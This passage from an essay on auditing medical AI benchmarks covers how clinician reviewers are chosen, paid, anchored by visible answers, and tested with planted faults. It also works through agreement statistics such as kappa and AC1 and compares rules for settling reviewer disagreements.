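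An easy precaution is to have all reviewers judge the same ten or so practice cases first, compare their answers and agree on the threshold. This should catch a reviewer who has understood "incorrect" differently from everyone else, though it won't make the reviewers' judgments identical.

### The panel and its pay

Tang and colleagues give more detail than most about the panel for ClinDEF, the benchmark that generates patients from a disease database. They invited two attending physicians in internal medicine, one emergency physician, and two doctoral researchers with formal training in clinical diagnosis. All five had reviewed structured cases before, and the team trained them on the protocol. Each read the same 200 randomly chosen simulated cases and judged whether the simulated patient or examiner had disclosed the diagnosis before the model playing doctor reached it, and whether the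 patient's and examiner's responses fitted the disease and established medical reasoning. By majority vote, 99.0% of cases (198) had no leak and 93.5% (187) were coherent and realistic.

The paper describes all five reviewers as "licensed clinicians", but training in diagnosis is not the same as experience treating patients. A case could pass if the two researchers and only one of the three practising physicians approved it.

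A majority vote can also overrule a specialist who spots a problem the other reviewers miss. The appendix includes one generated patient, a 35-year-old woman who bled heavily in childbirth and then could not breastfeed. This history suggests Sheehan's syndrome, in which blood loss damages the pituitary gland. Prolactin, the pituitary hormone that drives milk production, is then usually low, but hers is high. Her record also lists raised macroprolactin, a mostly inactive form of the hormone, which might explain the discrepancy. An endocrinologist could judge whether it does, but an emergency physician might not notice the discrepancy at all. If only one of the five reviewers noticed it, the case would pass.

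The same patient takes long-term thyroid and adrenal hormones. A doctor who hears about both will think of pituitary failure almost at once. But the leakage question covered only direct disclosure, so the 99.0% means that the diagnosis was rarely named too early and doesn't rule out strong hints.

AI Hospital matched reviewers to specialties by hiring doctors from the department each record came from. This is harder for a benchmark that spans hundreds of diseases. A reasonable compromise is to have a generalist read every case and send a case to a specialist whenever the generalist ticks "cannot judge" or the answer depends on a specialised test. The specialist's objection should then stand unless someone can answer it, even if most reviewers vote against it.

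Tang and colleagues paid each reviewer $15 for every 20 cases (75 cents a case), which came to $150 per reviewer and $750 in all. Each reviewer checked about 40 cases a day for five days. The consultations are fairly short, since most models reached a diagnosis within four to eight turns, but a reviewer still has to compare the conversation and test results with the disease.

At 75 cents a case, a reviewer's hourly pay depends on how fast they work. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulation research in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit one AI-drafted note. At that speed, 200 cases take 15 hours and pay $10 an hour. At one minute per case, the rate is $45 an hour. Physicians' incomes vary too much between countries to say which rate a reviewer would accept, but a flat fee per case rewards haste everywhere. Tang and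 colleagues also hired three experts to check their automated grader, at $1.50 a case. Each of those cases needed seven scores instead of two answers, so the fee per judgment fell from about 38 cents to 21.

The amount reviewers were paid doesn't prove whether they were careful. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush. Recording how long each case stays open is free and shows whether a reviewer approved several cases in a row after ten seconds each.

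### One physician for a whole benchmark

PhysAssistBench, the benchmark from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, consists of 324 sessions in which a model helps a physician with a real hospital record. Its reviewers were unpaid volunteers. One, a senior physician with 15 years of experience, read a quarter of the sessions. She judged whether each could really occur and whether it contained medical contradictions, and found 95% plausible. Two language-processing experts turned her objections into new instructions for the software that generates the sessions, then regenerated the rejected sessions with them.

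That fixed the sample but not the other 243 sessions. If 5% of those were also implausible, about 12 implausible sessions remained. Eight volunteer annotators, researchers in clinical AI and language processing, then checked every session and corrected the errors they found, including in 8% of the scoring items. But their task was to confirm that each item matched the reference answer, and a clinician would need to judge whether that answer was medically sound.

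The paper describes the whole benchmark as "physician-validated". The physician and the annotators rated all 324 sessions for how realistic the queries were and whether the four turns formed a clear workflow. The average rating was 4.37 out of 5. The physician in the lowest-scoring session asks about treating a catheter infection in patients on immunosuppressants, then orders tacrolimus, another immunosuppressant, for a patient who already takes others. The session lost points because one question sounded like a textbook. Neither rating covered whether the order was safe, which a transplant specialist might want to know.

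With only one reviewer, there is also no way to tell how strict that reviewer was. The 95% might have been 100% with a reviewer like Gaber's clinician 1, or well below 95% with one like clinician 2. Having a second physician review even 30 of the sessions would have given some idea of the first reviewer's strictness.

### Country, seniority and independence

A reviewer's country of practice matters more for treatment and referral than for diagnosis. The records behind PhysAssistBench and the referral study come from a hospital in Boston, while the clinicians in the referral study worked in Rome, Munich and Chicago. German patients can go straight to a specialist of their choice, so a German doctor may have a different view of where a patient should be sent. Drug choice can also differ by country. For the woman with pneumonia, many doctors would prefer levofloxacin to doxycycline, but British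 regulators restrict levofloxacin and related drugs to patients for whom other antibiotics are unsuitable, so a reviewer in Britain might prefer doxycycline. The form should therefore state which country's guidelines apply, and the panel should include someone who works under them.

Limited evidence suggests that, as expected, more experienced reviewers catch more errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. With only one error and six physicians, this is little more than an anecdote.

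Reviewers' independence from the case writers matters because the writers want their benchmark to pass and already know what each case is meant to show. A writer who intended the pneumonia case to be solvable will see the solution in it. In the referral study, the reviewers' institutions all appear among the authors' affiliations, so the reviewers were probably co-authors.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information that a patient urgently needs, offers a partial comparison of an author with an outside reviewer. Gringras, a physician, wrote the 60 scenarios and the reference answers. To check an automated grader, Gringras and a second physician each scored 100 model responses for the harm done by omissions, from 0 (none) to 4. Neither knew which model had written a response, and the second physician had not seen the reference answers. They gave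 the same score to 69 responses and were within one point on 98. Gringras was slightly harsher, with a mean score of 0.53 against 0.42. Someone who wrote the reference answers will probably notice more omissions, but with only one reviewer of each kind, the difference could just as well be due to temperament.

This exercise checked the grading, not the reference answers, so the two physicians could have agreed on all 100 scores even if a reference answer was clinically inadequate. One scenario involves a patient with ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no doctor willing to prescribe more. The reference answer requires an emergency schedule for reducing the dose over those ten days. Gringras acknowledges that no guideline validates that schedule and that nobody has adjudicated whether the answer is clinically adequate.

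The physicians also used the same scoring guide, which may have given them the same blind spot. Under the guide, a refusal that refers the patient to usable help can get a harm score no higher than 1. A second protocol, in which another model first checked a list of critical actions, gave much higher harm scores. It averaged 1.43 on the seven responses that both methods covered, while the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to show which method is right, but Gringras attributes the physicians' low scores to the guide. If that is right, different reviewers using the same guide would have given low scores too.

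An author can still provide useful evidence if colleagues hide information that could bias the review. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a clinician co-author reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing where each came from or how the automated evaluator had labelled it, and agreed with the evaluator on 22. Because the labels were hidden, the clinician could not simply approve them.

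### Why a visible answer influences the reviewer

Reviewers can see the case with its answer, the case alone, or the case with a machine-generated critique. Showing the case with its answer is the most common. AI Hospital's reviewers saw the full record, including the diagnosis, above the questions. Clinicians in the referral study rated specialties the model had already chosen.

Reviewers who see the answer first may anchor on it, meaning that it sways their judgment of the case. Suppose the pneumonia case gives the wrong answer, pulmonary embolism. A reviewer who starts from that answer will find support for it, because the woman's chest pain when she breathes in, fast pulse and low oxygen all fit a clot in the lung. A reviewer who reads the case first would notice the fever, the yellow sputum and the dense patch on the X-ray, and would probably write "pneumonia". Asking reviewers to name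 two findings that support the diagnosis helps against inattention, but it doesn't help much against anchoring here, because three findings fit the wrong diagnosis.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, and in 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

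These figures compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing helpful advice. Reading an image also differs from checking a written case, where a reviewer can point to the line that contradicts the answer. Still, someone who confirms a benchmark's reference answers is in much the same position as those radiologists. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. Telling reviewers whether a physician or a model wrote an answer is therefore unlikely to keep a wrong answer from misleading them.

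Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ran an experiment that comes closer to a case audit. GPT-4 wrote short patient cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation, and made some deliberately wrong versions. The 59 nurses and nine physicians on a paid online panel each read 21 cases, 10 with a correct recommendation and 11 with a wrong one, and accepted or rejected each recommendation.

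Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%), even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right and lost points for mistakes. On average they trusted the wrong recommendations less, but they often accepted them despite this doubt. An audit that relies on reviewers to act on vague unease may therefore miss errors.

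The result does not transfer directly to physicians who audit a benchmark. Most participants were nurses, nobody verified their credentials, and one of the two groups had only 45 seconds per case. Senior physicians with more time would probably do better. However, Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations could have been as high as 54% among the responses people gave. The participants also knew that half the cases contained an error, and reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious in an audit where one case in twenty is faulty.

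Reviewers do much better in some settings. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A mistranscribed word often looks wrong on the page, whereas a reviewer has to reason through the case to notice that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

### Confirmation and blind re-derivation

The alternative to confirming a reference answer is blind re-derivation. The reviewer works out an answer from the case alone, and someone then compares it with the reference answer. Physicians worked this way when Ye and colleagues re-examined MedCalc-Bench.

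One small audit used both approaches. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test of whether models notice missing information in clinical notes. A physician among the authors checked 70 items from different stages of the work in 58 minutes, about 50 seconds per item. In three of the stages, the physician was shown a verdict to endorse, for example that a note had been a good candidate for rejection, and endorsed all 24. In another stage, the physician graded the severity of 20 facts without seeing the existing grades, and matched 14 exactly.

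The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the visible verdicts caused the perfect score. Blind review also doesn't always produce disagreement. In a further stage, the physician judged ten notes on which two automated methods disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which result, and agreed with the same method every time. But Fox and colleagues recommend reading the 24 endorsements as a clinician "checking and not objecting", which fairly describes most confirmation audits.

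Blind re-derivation also tests whether a generated case contains enough information to reach the answer. ClinDEF's reviewers judged whether the findings fitted the disease, and a case too vague to separate pneumonia from influenza can pass that test. A reviewer who has to name a diagnosis from the case alone will notice that information is missing.

The main disadvantage is the extra time reviewers need. If confirming an answer takes one minute and working it out takes five, one reviewer would need a little over three hours to confirm the answers to 200 cases and nearly 17 hours to work them out. Answers that don't match the reference answer then take more time. "Pneumonia" and "community-acquired pneumonia of the right lower lobe" are the same answer for most purposes, but someone has to decide whether to count them as a match. When the answers really differ, the reference answer may be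 wrong, the case may be ambiguous, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. Clinicians misdiagnose hard cases, so a benchmark that discarded every case its reviewers failed to solve would lose many of its most useful ones. Each mismatch therefore needs adjudication, the procedure for settling disagreements about a case.

Reviewers can work out a diagnosis, a risk score or a prescription without seeing the reference answer. If the reference treatment is amoxicillin but the patient has an allergy that rules it out, a reviewer who notices the allergy and writes "levofloxacin" exposes the error without having to suspect it. Reviewers do need to see the rationale, because there are often several valid routes to one diagnosis and they have to judge whether the stated reasons are true.

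The two methods combine well. The reviewer first reads the findings and enters a diagnosis and a treatment, which the software locks. The software then reveals the reference answer, the rationale and the recorded treatment for the reviewer to judge. This second step adds perhaps a minute per case, and comparing the locked answers with the later judgments shows how often the reviewer changed their mind. For a simulated consultation, the reviewer can read the transcript with the diagnosis removed.

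If reviewing every case blind is too expensive, auditors can have reviewers judge a random 50 cases blind and confirm the rest. If blind review finds three faults in 50 cases and confirmation finds one in 150, confirmation is probably missing most faults.

### Adding a machine critique

A model's critique of each case can save the reviewer time by pointing to suspicious lines, but it can also waste time. For their census of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues had models search the notes for errors and keep the important ones, which left 5,898 candidates. Two other models, instructed to refute every candidate they defensibly could, left 618 unrefuted. Some of the rest may have been real errors, but a reviewer given the unfiltered list would have spent most of their time on objections that don't hold up.

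The faults a critique misses may be the bigger problem. In their study of missing information, Fox and colleagues compared each flawed note with a sound version of the same note and measured how often a model scored the flawed one lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight ways of prompting a model to judge the notes, the rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. A critique from such a model might flag the X-ray patch on the wrong side but not the missing allergy. A reviewer who assumes that anything not flagged is fine would then be worse off than one who had no critique.

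Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. Still, the most sensitive usable version flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. People may be better at this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, although *For the record* reports that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot.

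It is safest to show reviewers a machine critique after they have given their own verdict. They can then change the verdict, and auditors can distinguish the reviewer's objections from the machine's. A list of facts to check, without a verdict, seems less likely to anchor reviewers' judgment and could appear earlier.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Auditors also need to know how many faults their own panel misses. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer marks as faulty. It can't be calculated from an ordinary audit, because faults that everyone missed look the same as sound cases. Before the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, one physician checked the 42 cases with the diagnoses in view and corrected none of the reference diagnoses. GPT-4 may well have got them all right, since the cases were common ones, but a reviewer who overlooks half of all errors would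 also make few corrections.

Auditors can measure reviewers' sensitivity by planting faults. They take cases that passed careful earlier review, introduce one known fault into each, and mix them with the ordinary cases. The reviewers know that the set contains some altered cases but not which ones. If a reviewer flags 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a wide 95% interval of about 48% to 86%. With 42 of 60, the interval narrows to about 58% to 80%. Adding 20 planted cases to an audit of 200 increases the work by a tenth, which seems worthwhile because the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers miss faults.

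Unaltered sound cases are also useful because they show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm. That rate, together with the share of planted faults the reviewer catches, distinguishes a strict reviewer from a perceptive one. The 9.15% would look like real errors that clinician 1 had missed if Gaber's clinician 2 had flagged most planted faults and few sound cases, but like strictness if clinician 2 had rejected sound and faulty cases alike.

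The planted faults need to resemble the ones that the benchmark probably contains. An X-ray on the wrong side is easy to plant and catch, so a set made up of such faults would overstate the reviewers' sensitivity. A better set for the pneumonia case would also include the amoxicillin, the false claim about oxygen saturation and the unsupported diagnosis of a clot. Real faults from earlier audits of similar cases are the best source, when there are any. Auditors should report sensitivity separately for each type of fault. A reviewer who catches ten wrong-sided X-rays and misses ten dangerous prescriptions has an overall sensitivity of 50%, which hides the fact that they missed every dangerous prescription.

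Planting an omission is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, a checking panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The rejected attempts usually left the fact somewhere else in the note or made the note read unnaturally. About a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. Someone who deletes a patient's allergy from the history may leave it on the drug chart, and a reviewer who then approves the case hasn't missed anything. A second clinician should confirm that each planted fault is present.

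The test should also cover the procedure that produces the published figure. On a panel like ClinDEF's, two of the five reviewers could catch a planted fault and the majority vote would still pass the case. The panel can therefore be less sensitive than its best members. If the panel caught only half of the faulty cases and raised no false alarms, about 13% of ClinDEF's cases would be faulty, instead of the published 6.5%.

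One risk of planting faults is that somebody forgets to remove them. Auditors should keep the list of altered cases separate from the review files and restore the originals before anyone calculates a pass rate or releases the benchmark.

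## Measuring agreement and settling disagreements

Reviewers can be tested against a known answer when faults are planted, but the ordinary cases in an audit have no such answer, so benchmark makers usually report how often their reviewers agreed with each other. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) distinguishes reliability, the consistency of a judgment, from validity, which requires an outside standard. If every reviewer overlooks the penicillin allergy of the woman with pneumonia, they agree perfectly and the case is still wrong. Low agreement is a useful warning, but how low it looks depends heavily on the statistic used.

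### Six statistics for the same answers

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 cases and answer "yes" if a case is correct and "no" if it isn't. Both answer yes to 90 cases and no to 2. They disagree on the other 8, with each reviewer answering no to 4 that the other answered yes to. Percent agreement is the share of cases on which they gave the same answer, (90 + 2) / 100, or 92%.

Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the cases. Each reviewer said yes 94% of the time. Two people who ticked "yes" at random at that rate would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, of the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

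kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The other common statistics use the same formula with a different figure for chance agreement. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases each reviewer passed, p is their average, and n is the total number of ratings, here 200.

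| Statistic | Chance agreement | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None subtracted | – | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2p(1 − p) × n / (n − 1) | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| PABAK | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.113 | 0.91 |

Fleiss' kappa also works for panels of three or more. Krippendorff's alpha, usually written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, can handle missing ratings and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For yes/no answers, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the proportion of agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond that proportion.

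Kilem Gwet's AC1 statistic defines chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa. Gwet counts only agreement that arises when a reviewer guesses, and estimates that this becomes rarer as the answers become more lopsided. When two reviewers have the same pass rate, AC1's value for chance agreement equals the chance disagreement in Cohen's formula.

A popular scale by Landis and Koch assigns verbal labels to kappa values. On this scale, 0.29 would be "fair" and 0.91 would be "almost perfect", although both numbers describe the same 100 pairs of answers. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cutoffs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1.

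### Why kappa falls when nearly every case passes

If half of the 100 cases had been faulty, and the reviewers had both passed 46, both failed 46 and split on 8, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa, PABAK and AC1 would all be 0.84. Random ticking would produce 50% agreement in that audit, so the reviewers could exceed chance by up to 50 percentage points. When 94% of answers are "yes", random ticking produces 88.7% agreement, so they can exceed chance by at most 11.3 points, and splitting on eight cases removes 8 of those points.

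Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) found that it becomes noticeable once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. In most case audits, the most common answer accounts for far more than that. Zec and colleagues suggest that researchers always use AC1.

An audit is meant to find the few faulty cases, though, and kappa's low value fairly reflects how little the reviewers agreed on which cases to reject. Between them they rejected ten cases, but only two of those were rejected by both. When one reviewer rejected a case, the other did too only a third of the time. The AC1 of 0.91 mostly reflects the 90 cases that both passed.

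Agreement and AC1 can both be high even when one reviewer does no work. If the first reviewer rejects 6 of the 100 cases and the second ticks "yes" for all 100 without reading them, agreement is 94% and AC1 is 0.94, but kappa is 0. Answers may also be lopsided because reviewers don't know enough. In an example Zec and colleagues use, three people classified the designs of clinical trials and mostly answered "parallel", the standard design. Zec and colleagues think the three lacked the expertise to recognise rarer designs. Similarly, a clinician who can't see what is wrong with a transplant case will pass it, and AC1 will rise if a colleague can't see it either.

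PABAK has a similar drawback. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI findings on chest X-rays with those of radiologists, notes that PABAK assumes a prevalence of 50%, which is wrong for most diseases. It therefore removes the effects of prevalence even where they are informative. The choice of statistic also changed which finding had the lowest agreement, which was fractures by kappa but pneumonia by PABAK and AC1.

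The four counts are more useful than any statistic calculated from them. If neither reviewer ever rejects a sound case and they overlook faults independently, the first reviewer seems to catch about a third of all faults, because that reviewer caught 2 of the 6 that the second caught. The first reviewer's 6 rejections would then be a third of the total, so 18 cases would be faulty and both reviewers would have missed 8 of them. (Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches.) But if both reviewers catch every fault and the 8 splits were all false alarms, only 2 cases are faulty. The same answers, with the same AC1 of 0.91, are therefore compatible with either 2% or 18% of the benchmark's cases being faulty.

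### How much clinicians agree in practice

Agreement is lowest on questions of taste. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, built a simulated patient who describes symptoms vaguely. They showed three physicians 41 conversations, each with two versions of the patient's last reply, and asked which version was more like a real patient, allowing ties. Each pair of physicians gave the same answer in 29 to 42% of the conversations, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three options. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06.

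Won and colleagues attribute this partly to the kappa paradox, but AC1, which they added because it resists the paradox, was only 0.06. They also report that two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of the conversations. If three people chose at random among three options, at least two would agree 78% of the time.

One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 conversations as ties, mostly when the patient's problem lay outside digestive disease. The form had no "cannot judge" option, so the gastroenterologist apparently used "tie" instead. On the other 19 conversations AC1 was 0.48, and Won and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limits of the specialist's expertise. But part of the improvement is automatic, because excluding every case that one reviewer called a tie also excludes many of that reviewer's disagreements. The other two physicians agreed on 41.5% of all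 conversations and 42.1% of the selected 19, so the selection barely changed their agreement.

The same study reports an AC1 of 0.98 for three annotators who compared 265 of the simulated patient's replies with the patient's profile. They found that 0.75% of the replies contradicted the profile. This task is easier than judging realism, but with so few contradictions AC1 was almost bound to be high. Two annotators who each flagged 1% of the replies, but never the same ones, would also score 0.98.

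Ten German physicians agreed much better on whether short clinical answers were correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), all ten marked five models' answers to the same 200 questions. On average, pairs agreed on 84.1% of the answers. The average kappa was 0.61, PABAK was 0.68 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60.

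Lopsided answers affect kappa here too. Physicians agreed most often, 89.1% of the time, on the answers from a small model that was right on only 13.6% of the questions. They agreed on just 82.9% of the answers from a larger model in the same family, yet kappa was higher for the larger model (0.66 against 0.62).

These physicians could see the reference answer when they graded models' answers, which gave them a common standard and probably raised their agreement. Reviewers who judge the reference answer itself have no such standard. The physicians agreed much less about how hard each question was, with an alpha of 0.21.

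Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, planted errors in step-by-step medical reasoning. Two physicians independently labelled the steps in each of 1,000 examples as sound or faulty. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69, before anyone corrected their labels. Agreement was lower than in the worked example, but kappa was far higher because sound and faulty steps were about equally common.

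But both physicians started from the same labels, proposed by the software that had planted the errors. If a physician accepted these as accurate, they became that physician's labels, so two physicians who clicked "accept" without reading would have agreed on every step. The 0.69 therefore measures agreement between physicians who worked independently of each other but not of the software.

Agreement was lower for the clinical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. Two or three physicians from a group of eight labelled each case, judging whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards four values, such as the patient's autonomy. They gave the same label 59.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels was 0.53. The eight physicians had also helped build or approve the benchmark, so outsiders might agree less.

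In 83% of the disagreements, one physician had chosen "neutral" and the other had not. The physicians usually differed over how much an option had to affect the patient's autonomy before it was no longer neutral, and seldom over whether it respected or overrode that autonomy. A clearer threshold in the instructions might have settled many of these cases.

### Majority vote, any flag, discussion or a third reviewer

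When reviewers disagree about a case, somebody has to decide whether it stays in the benchmark. Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of faulty cases and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. Under a majority rule, where at least two reviewers must flag a case, the panel catches 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%, of faulty cases. If any single flag is enough, the panel misses a faulty case only when all three reviewers miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The panel wrongly flags 0.7% of sound cases under the majority rule and 14% under the any-flag rule.

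The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, 50 of them faulty. The last row adds an adjudicator who rereads every flagged case and is right nine times in ten.

| Rule | Faulty cases caught | Sound cases flagged | Faulty cases left | Sound cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% | 15 | 48 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.7% | 11 | 7 |
| Any flag from three | 97% | 14% | 1 | 135 |
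| Any flag, then an adjudicator | 88% | 1.4% | 6 | 14 |

A majority vote mainly keeps sound cases from being wrongly rejected. It catches only slightly more faults than a single reviewer does, and it catches fewer if each reviewer catches less than half of them. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of faults would catch 35% by majority. A 40% catch rate is plausible, since the nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations. ClinDEF's majority vote among five reviewers has the same weakness.

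Many teams use two reviewers and bring in a third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match, and it takes much less work. In the table's example, the first two reviewers would disagree on about 11% of the cases, so the panel would need about 2,110 readings instead of 3,000. The third reviewer never sees the 9% of faulty cases that the first two both passed.

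Philipp and colleagues used this method for the 3,600 questions outside their shared set. Two physicians marked the five answers to each question, and a tenth physician added an independent vote when there was no majority. The extra vote settled 2,537 of 2,770 open answers. The physicians didn't discuss their disagreements, and 2.0% of answers across the whole benchmark still had no verdict.

Those 2.0% include 120 answers that had a majority until the tenth physician voted. A new vote can create a tie only if there was a single vote before it, so one of the first two physicians must have abstained or left no usable rating, and the original "consensus" was one person's opinion. The median abstention rate rose from 2.7% for the easiest questions to 13.7% for the hardest, so these single opinions are probably concentrated among harder questions, where a second opinion would be most valuable.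 Benchmark makers who ignore abstentions when counting votes should require at least two actual votes.

Discussion works best when one reviewer has noticed something the other hasn't. If one reviewer approves amoxicillin for a woman with pneumonia and the other points out that she is allergic to it, they can settle the disagreement quickly without a vote. Discussion is less reliable on matters of judgment, where a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. Discussion also makes the reviewers' verdicts dependent on each other, so they should record their own answers first, and auditors should keep those answers.

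### When reviewers share a blind spot

The figures in the table assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Reviewers from one specialty have the same gaps in their knowledge, and reviewers who see the same wrong answer may all anchor on it. Suppose that no one on the panel can detect 20% of the faults, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but the share the panel catches falls from 97% to 80% under the any-flag rule, and only from 78% to 77% under the majority rule. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't raise either figure above 80%, but adding one from another specialty might.

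Shared blind spots also raise agreement between reviewers without making them any better at finding faults. Two of these reviewers would give the same verdict on 58% of faulty cases if their mistakes were independent, but on about 82% with the shared blind spot.

The any-flag rule is most attractive when flagged texts are repaired rather than deleted, because a false alarm then only creates extra work. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *MedErrBench* for a collection of English, Chinese and Arabic clinical texts with planted errors. Two clinicians independently reviewed every text. Typing errors were simply corrected, and the team revised anything else that either clinician had flagged. The two clinicians never proposed conflicting corrections.

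One clinician found problems in 5% of the Chinese texts and the other in 6.5%. These similar rates don't show that they flagged the same texts, and Ma and colleagues don't report the overlap. If the second clinician flagged every text the first did, kappa is 0.86, and the any-flag rule led to revisions in 6.5% of the texts. If they never flagged the same text, kappa is −0.06, though AC1 is still 0.87, and the rule led to revisions in 11.5%. In that case, each clinician missed everything the other found, and a third would probably find more.

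The kinds of problem also differed by language. In the English test set, 7.5% of the texts had the wrong label. About 60% of those mistakes were confusions between "management" and "treatment", which overlap in ordinary medical usage, and this suggests that the two labels need better definitions. Clinicians found problems in about 12% of the Arabic texts, including medical faults such as outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections.

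### Does a second reviewer help?

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) compares single and double review, which few studies do. Six language models wrote exam questions and then screened one another's questions as well as their own. Five physicians answered 90 of the approved questions without seeing the reference answers. Their answers matched the reference on 73.3% of the 30 questions given to one physician, and on 91.7% of the 60 given to two physicians, with a third to break ties.

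The comparison is confounded because the two sets contained different questions. The smaller set had only 30, and the 95% intervals overlap (56 to 86% and 82 to 96%). The third physicians came from the same panel and didn't know how their colleagues had answered.

Other published figures help to explain the gap. The two physicians were both right or both wrong on 41 of the 60 questions, and AC1 was 0.50. These figures are consistent with the panel's 92% score only if both were right on 36 questions, both were wrong on 5, and the third physician sided with the reference answer in all 19 splits. The two physicians were then right about 76% of the time on average, close to the 73% in the other set, so the questions were probably about equally hard and the gain came from the tie-breaks. But a physician who is right 76% of the time would settle 19 splits in a row correctly only about once in 200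 attempts. A majority of three such physicians should score about 85%, which is a better estimate than 92% of how another panel would score.

The physicians could also flag questions as inaccurate or illogical. They flagged 17 of the 90, and 16 of those flags came from only one physician. A physician outside the panel, with access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, then reviewed the flagged questions and upheld the original answer every time.

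If all 17 were false alarms, the physicians wrongly flagged about 12% of the questions they read, more than twice the rate in the table. Three such reviewers under an any-flag rule would remove about a third of all sound cases, so an adjudicator would be essential. But the adjudicator may have been too lenient. Nobody measured how many bad questions this person would have caught, and an AI search tool may share errors with the models that wrote and screened the questions. Auditors could test for leniency by planting faults in a few of the cases they send for adjudication.

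Zheng and colleagues gave language models an even larger role. One physician labelled each example and another checked it, but a physician's correction counted only if at least two of three models supported it. The team dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidates because too few models supported the correction. This removes careless corrections, but also cases in which a physician noticed an error that the models failed to detect. A benchmark for finding medical errors needs those cases, and without them models will probably score too high.

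### Bad case or real clinical latitude?

Reviewers sometimes disagree without either making a mistake, as in the choice between levofloxacin and doxycycline for the woman with pneumonia. Having a third doctor decide would hide that competent doctors differ on this choice.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* is an extreme example because it deliberately used dilemmas with two defensible options. When 25 physicians chose between the options, Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. This low agreement shows that the benchmark contains the kind of dilemmas it was meant to, though it would be an alarming sign of a faulty answer key if each case were supposed to have one correct answer.

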